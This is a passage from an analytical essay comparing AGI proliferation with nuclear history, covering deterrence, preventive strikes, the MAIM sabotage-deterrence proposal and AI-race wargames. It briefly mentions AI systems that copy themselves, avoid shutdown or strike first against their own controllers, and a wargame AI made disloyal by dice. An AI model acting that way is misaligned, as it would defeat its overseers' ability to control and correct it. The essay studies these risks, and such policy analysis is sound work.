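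The Baruch Plan was in principle fairer than halting every AGI project except the leader's, because the United States would eventually have given up its own nuclear weapons programme too. But during the transition it would have kept its bombs while foreigners took charge of Soviet mines. An AGI leader that asks its rivals to stop first should expect them to be as suspicious as the Soviet Union was. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy.

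During the four years when the United States was the only nuclear state, some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless Moscow accepted international control of nuclear weapons. President Truman did not do so. The United States had only about fifty bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. In this case the first nuclear state let a rival catch up, but an AGI project with a larger advantage might choose differently.

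### Bombing the newcomers

Some governments have tried to stop new nuclear programmes by force. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Iraq to start a larger and more secret programme. Ending that programme took a war and years of inspections. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and nobody has found good evidence that Syria tried again.

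In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons grade. For months after the attacks, inspectors could not verify where this uranium was.

Bombing worked best in Syria, which had a single unfinished reactor and apparently no backup. It works less well once a state has experts and material it can move. AGI weights would be much easier to move than uranium, so a strike would have to destroy the chips that run them.

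None of these three countries had a nuclear weapon. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised a similar possibility in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but neither government attacked. No state has ever disarmed a nuclear-armed rival by force. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to halt all other AGI projects, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Force has at least some record of delaying newcomers, which would be its purpose under a limit on proliferation.

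### Whether more nuclear states mean more danger

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world safer, though he thought a rapid spread would be dangerous. He reasoned that a state needs only a few weapons that can survive an attack to make any attacker fear losing its own cities. In his view, leaders don't have to be wise or kind for this to work, as long as they are unwilling to bring about their own country's destruction.

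Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their 1995 book, replied that military organisations, not perfectly rational states, control the weapons. Officers tend to favour preventive war more than civilians do. They may follow routines that leave weapons exposed to attack, and complicated systems fail in unforeseen ways. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan describes how the US Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from California as scheduled during the Cuban missile crisis, apparently without anyone considering how it might look to Moscow.

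Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito analysed the same question formally in *Nuclear Proliferation and the Probability of Nuclear War* (1981), separating deliberate war from accidental war. Another nuclear state can make a deliberate attack less attractive because one more country might retaliate, but it also adds one more place where an accident can happen. The total risk can therefore rise or fall, as it can when the number of AGI controllers grows.

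Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker argued in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation* (1982) that giving nuclear weapons to the non-nuclear rivals of nuclear states could reduce the risk of nuclear war, because the weapons are most likely to be useful against an enemy that has none.

By this reasoning, if there are ten rival states, stopping at three with the weapon is worse than stopping at one, because it creates more unequal pairs, in which only one state has the weapon. There are 9 unequal pairs when one state has it, 21 when three do, 25 when five do and none when all ten do. But alliances protect many of the weaker states, and nuclear states have fought several wars against non-nuclear ones since 1945 without using the bomb. The only nuclear attacks took place when one state had a monopoly.

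The record of India and Pakistan gives both Waltz and Sagan some support. The two countries fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI, probably have nuclear-related roles. Both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Fear of nuclear war seems to have limited the fighting without preventing it, and a mistake about what those bases contained could have been disastrous.

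### What 81 years without a nuclear war can prove

There have been several close calls. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though witnesses disagree about how close he came.

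On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket launches.

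Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of going 81 years without one would be 44 per cent. At 2 per cent a year the chance would be 20 per cent, and at 3.6 per cent it would be 5 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out a constant annual risk much above 3.6 per cent. That isn't very reassuring, because at that rate a nuclear war would be more likely than not within 19 years.

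The record is more informative if we count each nuclear state separately. The nine states have had the bomb for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each had a 1 per cent chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the rate invented for the earlier example about Herd's plan, the chance of getting through those 500 years without one would be less than 1 per cent. So if AGI controllers behave like nuclear states, that example was too pessimistic. But the record is still consistent with a rate of 0.6 per cent per year, at which five controllers would face a 26 per cent risk of catastrophe over ten years and a 78 per cent risk over fifty.

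These calculations treat all years as equally dangerous and independent of each other, which is clearly wrong, since October 1962 was much more dangerous than a typical month. The record is also biased because people can only count the years after a war if they survive it. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so this bias weakens the evidence without destroying it. Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that deterrence will fail in the long run. That is true of any risk that never falls to zero, but Herd's plan needs peace only until somebody solves value alignment. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it would take nearly 700 years for a war to become more likely than not.

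### How an AGI differs from a bomb

Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. Somebody who steals the weights of an AGI has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Sarah Kreps points out in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that inspectors could count missiles, but states can copy code, conceal it, or disclose only part of it.

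Large AI projects are still visible in other ways. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, notes that they need a great deal of electricity and huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers. But finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for, which makes inspection harder. The projects may also become less visible over time. Physics largely fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, but better algorithms reduce how much computing an AI system needs. If the requirement halved every year, a project that took a million chips today would take about a thousand in ten years. A limit on computing for AGI would therefore have to tighten to stay effective, while the limit on uranium has worked for decades with much the same thresholds.

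Nuclear weapons also changed fairly slowly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, describes how bombers, long-range missiles and multiple warheads arrived one at a time, so a rival usually had time to protect its forces. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern missiles in the mid-1950s, before the Soviet Union had nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Brundage expects AI to change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Governments took many years to develop the hotlines and habits of the Cold War, and those who control AGI might have to develop their own much faster.

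Governments owned nuclear weapons from the start, but private companies lead AI development. This matters for stability because companies have no nuclear weapons. If three American companies each controlled an AGI, their government would have to keep the peace between them with ordinary laws and police. Kreps worries that companies could also cause an international crisis by accident, since their timetables and incentives may differ from their government's.

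Nuclear weapons have been lost and have crashed to the ground, but none has ever copied itself or tried to avoid being switched off. Rendall and colleagues think an AI system and the people in charge of it could each come to fear an attack from the other. Both could then have a reason to strike first, even if they would prefer to cooperate. Perfect intent alignment would remove this danger, but if alignment worked only most of the time, each additional AGI would add a risk with no real nuclear equivalent.

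The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AGI may be that AGI does not provide a second strike. A nuclear submarine can survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker's cities. An AGI controller can hide copies of the weights almost anywhere, but they are of little use without data centres, which are large and stay in one place. A government that loses its data centres would have to rely on its army and nuclear weapons to retaliate.

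### Whether AGI could cancel nuclear retaliation

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, described three ways to do that in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. An attacker could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons, disable the communications the rival needs to order a launch, or intercept the missiles that survive.

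The political scientist James Fearon, who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, doubts that AGI would make any of these reliable. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse against the real enemy. The defender could add decoys or choose its movements at random, and even a very intelligent AGI could not predict random movements without more information.

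Some invented numbers show how hard it is to escape retaliation. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of forty mobile launchers, independently, it destroys all of them only 13 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent for each launcher, it succeeds 67 per cent of the time. If each launcher carries one missile, a defence that stops nine out of ten missiles raises the chance of escaping retaliation in the 95 per cent case from 13 to 82 per cent. But if the attacker also misses one submarine with twenty missiles, at least one of those gets through the defence 88 per cent of the time.

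Submarines are therefore a large part of the problem. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, and the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles. Winter-Levy says submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more optimistic about finding them. He proposes satellites that detect their wakes with radar or search for them with lasers, and underwater drones to follow them once spotted. The lasers would need clear weather and could detect submarines down to about 200 metres. In another essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that an attack would be easiest in peacetime, because most of the rival's weapons would be in known places and only a handful of submarines would be at sea.

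The US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States did not attack. It would have had to destroy the Soviet land-based missiles as well, and its tracking did not guarantee that it could find every submarine.

Pimpale's main argument is that a disarming strike has been impossible in practice because it was too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper for the leading country. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Defence becomes worthwhile if AI reduces the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile.

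That is a hundredfold reduction, however, and a tenfold one would only make the two sides equal. His evidence also leaves much of the reduction unexplained. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending, so eliminating both would make a rocket two or three times cheaper. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale expects this because the price of many parts mostly covers engineering and testing.

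The number of interceptors needed is another obstacle, because those in orbit spend most of their time over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600. At that ratio, 32,000 interceptors could stop about twenty such missiles launched together from one area. This might be enough against what survived a very successful first strike, but not against a whole arsenal. Fearon adds that instead of launching missiles, a state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities or send them by sea. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defence.

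Cyberattacks on the launch system might take fewer resources. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, reply that the weapons are old, simple and not connected to a network, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. (Goldstein also helped build the Lag-Attack-Defense model.) A frightened government could also let more officers order a launch, or install a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless somebody keeps stopping it. Either measure would help preserve its ability to retaliate but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

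AI may even help the side that wants to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the analyst Edward Geist, who thinks AI could improve military deception so much that it becomes a "fog of war machine". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase to describe a danger, since such deception could also hide an attacker's intentions.

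Fearon recognises that nobody can refute the possibility of an AGI with unlimited powers. He writes that if an AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI work everywhere at once, and no government could be trusted to build it first. He considers this possibility a poor basis for policy. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, and compare people guessing at the limits of superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They are right that Fearon can't rule out such a threat. But most of the obstacles he describes are physical, such as the time it takes to build sensors and interceptors, and even a very intelligent system would have to build them.

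The outcome probably depends on how far ahead the leader is and how long the lead lasts. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has far more warheads but little ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent might protect it only for a time. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm or pressure economically. This seems reasonable, and it supports a limit that allows both the United States and China to have AGI over one that allows only the leader to have it.

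Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war long before such a strike became possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that even the impression that a rival can find hidden weapons could undermine deterrence, and that AI may shorten the time leaders have to decide. Petrov had minutes to judge whether his warning system was wrong. An officer who believed an enemy AGI could disable his country's missiles within seconds might not wait that long.

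Even a secure arsenal protects only what its owner would risk a nuclear war to defend. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib expect that a rival's nuclear weapons would not stop a state with AGI from winning more proxy wars. It is also unclear whether a government would use nuclear weapons in response to the sabotage of a data centre. Tan is probably wrong that the loser of an AGI race could not retaliate at all, but its threat to do so might not be credible until the country's survival was at stake.

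Nuclear retaliation also complicates Herd's own proposal. If the United States and China agreed to be the only countries with AGI, seven other nuclear states would be outside the agreement. The two countries could hardly bomb Russia's data centres as Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, so they would have to offer Russia enough to persuade it not to build AGI, or let it join the agreement.

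## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI projects

Damaging a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects might be easier than disarming the rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such damage could keep AI powers in balance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

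Their "multipolar strategy" combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under deterrence, each great power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and other dangerous groups. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse. Competitiveness means staying strong in the meantime, for example by making AI chips at home in case a war cuts off the supply from Taiwan.

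The result would closely resemble the limit on proliferation that Herd defended, but Herd relied on communication and agreements to keep the peace, while Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on each power's ability to sabotage the others' AI projects.

### From the trigger to the attack

They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that the only state with superintelligence could overpower every other state, and that a state that lost control of superintelligence could endanger everyone. States would therefore want to stop a rival's project whether or not they expected the rival to control it, and a state that foresees this has less reason to start one.

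The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival had a huge number of AIs designing the next generation without human researchers.

A state that already spies on its rival's AI projects would first covertly sabotage their training. If the rival carried on, the state would turn to open cyberattacks, and only then to physical attacks on data centres. Barnett and Scher add chip supply chains to the possible targets. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney extends the possible steps as far as nuclear weapons, but considers the violent steps much less likely than the mild ones.

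Several measures would, in theory, keep sabotage from escalating into war. States would tell each other what they would respond to and how, and keep talking as the technology changed. They would build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack killed fewer people and looked less like the start of an invasion. They would avoid protecting the centres so heavily that only missiles could disable them. Inspections would gradually replace spying. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

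Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a strike before the rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses what kept the Cold War peaceful, when neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very encouraging, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

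### How far everyone may go

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a way to avoid both a monopoly and a general halt. Rivals would sabotage any bid for a monopoly, but states could keep building and using AI that stays below the threshold for sabotage. Barnett and Scher describe a similar world in which threats keep AI capabilities low, and *Against racing to AGI* describes one in which nobody builds superintelligence.

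So everyone would stop at a threshold, but it would be hard to monitor. An AGI could do AI research, so its controllers could cross the threshold by giving it a new task. Rivals would have to know what each AGI was doing as well as where it was. States could set the threshold earlier, at systems that cannot yet replace researchers. Violations would then be easier to spot, but nobody would have AGI, and MAIM would amount to a moratorium enforced by sabotage.

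A looser version would let more projects continue. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. In April 2025, they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. A defender of MAIM replied under their essay that this fits the theory, because the gap between two states matters more than how capable either state's AI is. On this view, two states that stayed level could both pass the threshold without provoking each other.

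Rivals might still fear that one of them would lose control of its systems. If controllers can reliably control their AGIs, as Herd assumes, that fear disappears and the threat of sabotage only has to hold the leader back until the follower catches up. Stealing a rival's model weights could also help, and the same reply counts it as arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Used this way, MAIM would protect the second AGI project from the first rather than halt AGI development.

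Even if two countries were level in the lead, Russia would still be behind. Hendrycks and Khoja think nuclear powers with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting the leaders' projects or stealing their models.

### Signs that a rival has gone too far

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM meets none of them reliably. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a leader in AI could add a few more chips and automate a little more research each month without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. It may already be getting harder to distinguish research that AI assists from research that it does alone. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering.

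Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can deter too. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has brought down the US power grid. This is a fair point about thresholds, but everybody would notice a national blackout, whereas a state might not notice that its rival had automated AI research.

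They also argue that a rival would learn from early sabotage that it had crossed a line. But in the same essay, they say that MAIM works even if the victim cannot tell who is responsible. A single act of sabotage can hardly warn the rival and also hide who did it. If a training run fails for no clear reason, its owners learn nothing about anyone's red lines. To warn them, the attacker has to reveal itself and risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US government's 2018 nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

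Speed is another difficulty. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which tests the theory against the usual conditions for deterrence, David Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if a recursion would be faster. That is reasonable, but moving the red lines earlier brings the arrangement closer to a general halt.

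Spies can probably see a lot now, because security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to reach the highest level of security, because rivals could then no longer spy on them. This conflicts with nonproliferation, because other thieves might steal weights that a rival's spies can reach. Security that stopped criminals but not great powers might serve both purposes, unless AI made criminals nearly as capable as great powers.

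### Projects that are hard to stop

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to sabotage because the hardware costs billions of dollars, the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and the chips come through a fragile supply chain. Mazarr doubts that anybody could do enough damage. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets, and he thinks neither country could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. Sabotage therefore seems more likely to delay a project than to end it, though a six-month delay might be enough for a rival to catch up.

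Sabotaging AI projects will probably get harder. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms, better chips and methods for training across many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. AI could also repair software flaws so quickly that cyberattacks stop working. States would then have only missiles left, without the milder early steps meant to prevent a war. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any large underground data centre, or that rivals could agree to keep their computing power concentrated. Both ideas might work for data centres, but it is hard to see how either would stop somebody from using a better algorithm.

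The threat may also fail to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Mazarr and two other RAND researchers, who argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival sabotage it. Suppose finishing first is worth 100, giving up is worth 0, and a sabotaged state loses 5 in wasted investment. The state should then try if its chance of finishing first is above about 5 per cent. If sabotage led to a war that raised the loss to 100, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. So to be deterred, a determined state has to fear a war, which the gradual steps are meant to avoid. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if the threat doesn't deter, because it slows the project and forces the rival to spend money on protection.

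Delaney estimates the odds of each step in the sequence, assuming the United States is in the lead. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks delay the American projects by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. These figures imply about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen, and a 17 per cent chance that the attacks cause such a delay but the United States does not back down. They are one analyst's guesses, but even someone who finds MAIM fairly plausible should expect it to fail dangerously about two-thirds as often as it works.

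### Why the leader cannot simply promise restraint

A leading country could try to avoid all this by promising never to use superintelligence against other countries. James Fearon's 1995 theory of war explains why its rivals might not believe the promise. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. But a side that is getting stronger will soon be able to demand better terms, and it cannot guarantee that it won't. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

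Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, and each would lose 20 in a war, whoever wins. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. If the leader offers the follower 40 permanently and keeps 60, both do better than by fighting. But once the leader has superintelligence, the follower's chance of winning will fall to 5 per cent, and fighting will be worth −15 to it. The leader could then take everything, and the follower would have to accept. The follower expects this, so it would rather fight now for 30 than trust an offer of 40. This is true even though both states have judged each other's strength correctly, and even if the leader's offer is sincere.

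A fast-growing AGI lead could change the balance of power more in a year than it normally changes in decades. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe two ways this makes the leading government's promises less credible. Money or reputation that the government stakes on its word today may seem trivial once it can dominate everyone. Its leaders may also be replaced, or want different things once they have that much power. Patell and Guest think it is difficult for the United States to make a credible promise if everyone is certain that it will gain overwhelming power, but easier if its rivals have doubts. A rival that is unsure whether it faces any threat may need only a little reassurance not to start a war.

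Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think war would become much more likely if a rival's AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war more easily during an AI race.

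*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, analyses the conditions that would push states towards a preventive attack. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash among those who consider an attack least likely, and Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, sums up the RAND research in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, by saying that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is a serious problem for MAIM. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, leaders must already believe in MAIM for it to work, but the belief that would make a leader hesitate to race also gives the follower a reason to attack.

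The leader could make its promise more credible by giving up something it can't take back. In the example, anything worth more than 30 that the follower could keep would be enough. Handing over model weights might qualify, and would also keep the balance of power from shifting so far. Delaney, as well as Patell and Guest, also discusses training the leader's AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. In Delaney's version, the AI would also block attempts to build a new AI without this rule. Such a system would not be purely intent-aligned, and the rival would need a way to check that it had the rule.

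### Two states six months apart

Whether a threat of sabotage keeps the peace can depend on the quality of each side's intelligence about the other. In a hypothetical case, state A is six months ahead of state B and will soon be able to automate its AI research, which would make it ten times faster. By the time B could do the same, A would have done five years' worth of research at its earlier pace.

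B thinks that being dominated would do it 100 units of harm. Attacking A's data centres would do B 30 units of harm, mostly because it might start a wider war, and would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping A. Attacking is worthwhile if B thinks the chance that A has started is more than a third, since 30 ÷ (0.9 × 100) is a third. At first, B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A has started in secret. Its spies look for a warning sign, such as a jump in electricity use that no new product explains.

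| | Good intelligence | Poor intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sign if A has started | 99% | 90% |
| Chance of a sign if A has not started | 1% | 30% |
| Chance that A has started, given a sign | 96% | 43% |
| Chance that A has started, given no sign | under 1% | 3% |

With good intelligence, B almost never attacks unless A has really started. A knows this, so it has a strong reason to hold back. If automated research would take a year to give A a decisive advantage, B also has time to protest and try mild interference before doing anything more severe.

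With poor intelligence, B attacks whenever it sees the sign, although the sign is more likely than not to be a false alarm. Even if A has kept its word, B attacks 30 per cent of the time. A might hide or fortify its data centres purely in self-defence, which B would see as further evidence of guilt. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of something like this, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would carry these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are right that B would be afraid anyway, and the inspections they propose would give B better intelligence about its rival. But a state can prepare sabotage on its own, while inspections need its rival's consent, so the sabotage would probably be ready before the inspections were.

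Even with perfect intelligence, B may attack early if its chance to stop A is running out. Suppose B can see everything A does and gives even odds that A will start within the year. If an attack will still work 90 per cent of the time by then, waiting carries an expected loss of 20, because half the time B has to attack, which loses it 30, and accept a 10 per cent chance of losing another 100. Attacking now carries an expected loss of 35, so B waits. But if A is fortifying its data centres and an attack will soon work only 40 per cent of the time, the expected loss from waiting rises to 45 and B should attack at once. A may have no intention of starting, but B can't count on that once it has lost the power to stop A. A very fast recursion would create the same pressure. If A needed two weeks to win and B needed a month to organise an attack, B could not wait for the recursion to start.

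This is a problem for Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, in which the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and disperse and harden their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI industries more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would let one state dominate. If he is right, B loses little by waiting, and A can safely protect its data centres. But if a six-month lead can grow into a five-year one, A could provoke an attack by preparing to survive it. It would be safer for both states to harden their data centres together while their AI capabilities were still close. This would also make each state's AGI more likely to survive a surprise attack, but neither state could then easily stop the other from automating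 its research.

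## Exercises with people and experiments with AI agents

In the last example, state B attacked whenever attacking had the smaller expected loss. A real government might panic, hesitate or think of something better. Armed forces have long used war games to find out what people do in such a position, and several groups now run them about AGI. Other researchers give AI models the same kind of role, which lets them observe many more decisions at much lower cost.

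### People playing governments and AI companies

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build powerful AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four or five hours. Its creators also made an online version but find the board game more instructive.

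Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years report that races between the teams were destabilising. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Axios reports that states that fell behind sometimes turned to military action. The facilitators conclude that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding a catastrophe.

The games produced both the agreements Herd hopes for and the kind of attack he fears. A count of how many ended in war, in a lasting agreement or with one dominant winner would help, but the organisers do not seem to have published one. Even if none of the 43 games had ended in war, the true rate could still be nearly 7 per cent by the usual statistical standard, and a small change to the rules might change that rate by much more.

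The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its 2025 scenario AI 2027, has its own exercise. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* of the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance uses a version that begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI as good at coding as its best engineers. Players act as the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, and the press and public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, played the AI in one game. He writes in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* that each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became steadily more capable.

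Adler also rolled dice to decide how well aligned the AI was. If the dice make it disloyal, the players face a different problem from the one Herd and his opponents argue about. A count of how these games ended would have to separate the wars that human players chose from the disasters that began with a disloyal AI.

According to a teaching walkthrough of *AI 2027*, roughly 25 exercises informed the scenario. The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have published a count of how they ended either. In *AI 2040*, its members now recommend delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They also propose that countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".

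This plan rejects both stopping all other projects and limiting AGI to a small club of projects. It is closest to a moratorium, backed by something like the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. But it should not be treated as a result of the exercises, because the group also drew on conversations with experts at AI companies and on direct experience at OpenAI. The games also depend heavily on who is playing. One participant in an AI Futures game thought the China team could have been bolder, and wanted to play again with China pressing for a deal early on.

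In RAND's exercises, by contrast, all the players are on the same side. They act as the senior members of the US National Security Council, with somebody playing the National Security Advisor, and have to agree on how the government should respond to an AI crisis. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 two-hour games using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 players a game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

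*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, and Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on another scenario, Two Moonshots. These games end when the players make a recommendation, and no rival team responds to it, so they cannot show how often two governments would go to war. They are better suited to finding out what officials would wish they had prepared. The newest report in the series, by Sytsma (2026), covers 26 games about AI disrupting the economy and lists what the players thought governments would need to get through the disruption.

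One of RAND's European exercises is more directly relevant to limiting proliferation. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, that criminals use for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure of its own. In the second turn, a competitor appears with an equally capable open-weight model that has few safety constraints. The government then loses the leverage it had in the first turn, because there is no longer a single company to pressure.

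The exercise shows how a limit could fail without an attack. It is not evidence that an open-weight model will appear, because the designers wrote that model into the story. The first turn also weakens a point in Herd's favour. A government can close a data centre on its own territory, but it may be slow to do so when the data centre belongs to a national champion it has funded.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Other players can supply some of those things, which is probably the best reason to hold such exercises. They are much less useful for judging what an AGI could do. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence. In a game, a facilitator's judgement, the rules or a roll of the dice determines whether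 a cyberattack on a data centre works, so an exercise cannot settle whether attacking is easier than defending. The players also face no real consequences for their choices, even in the last round.

Exercises could still test some claims about how people behave. Critch predicted that companies would race harder and take more risks if they feared sabotage. To test this, organisers could run one scenario many times and tell only half the groups that a rival plans to sabotage them. If the warning raised the share of groups that neglected safety from 30 to 60 per cent, about forty games of each kind would probably be enough to detect the difference. RAND has run enough games to make this practical, but none of the three organisations seems to have published such an experiment. The same method could compare games with three AGI controllers to games with nine.

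### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

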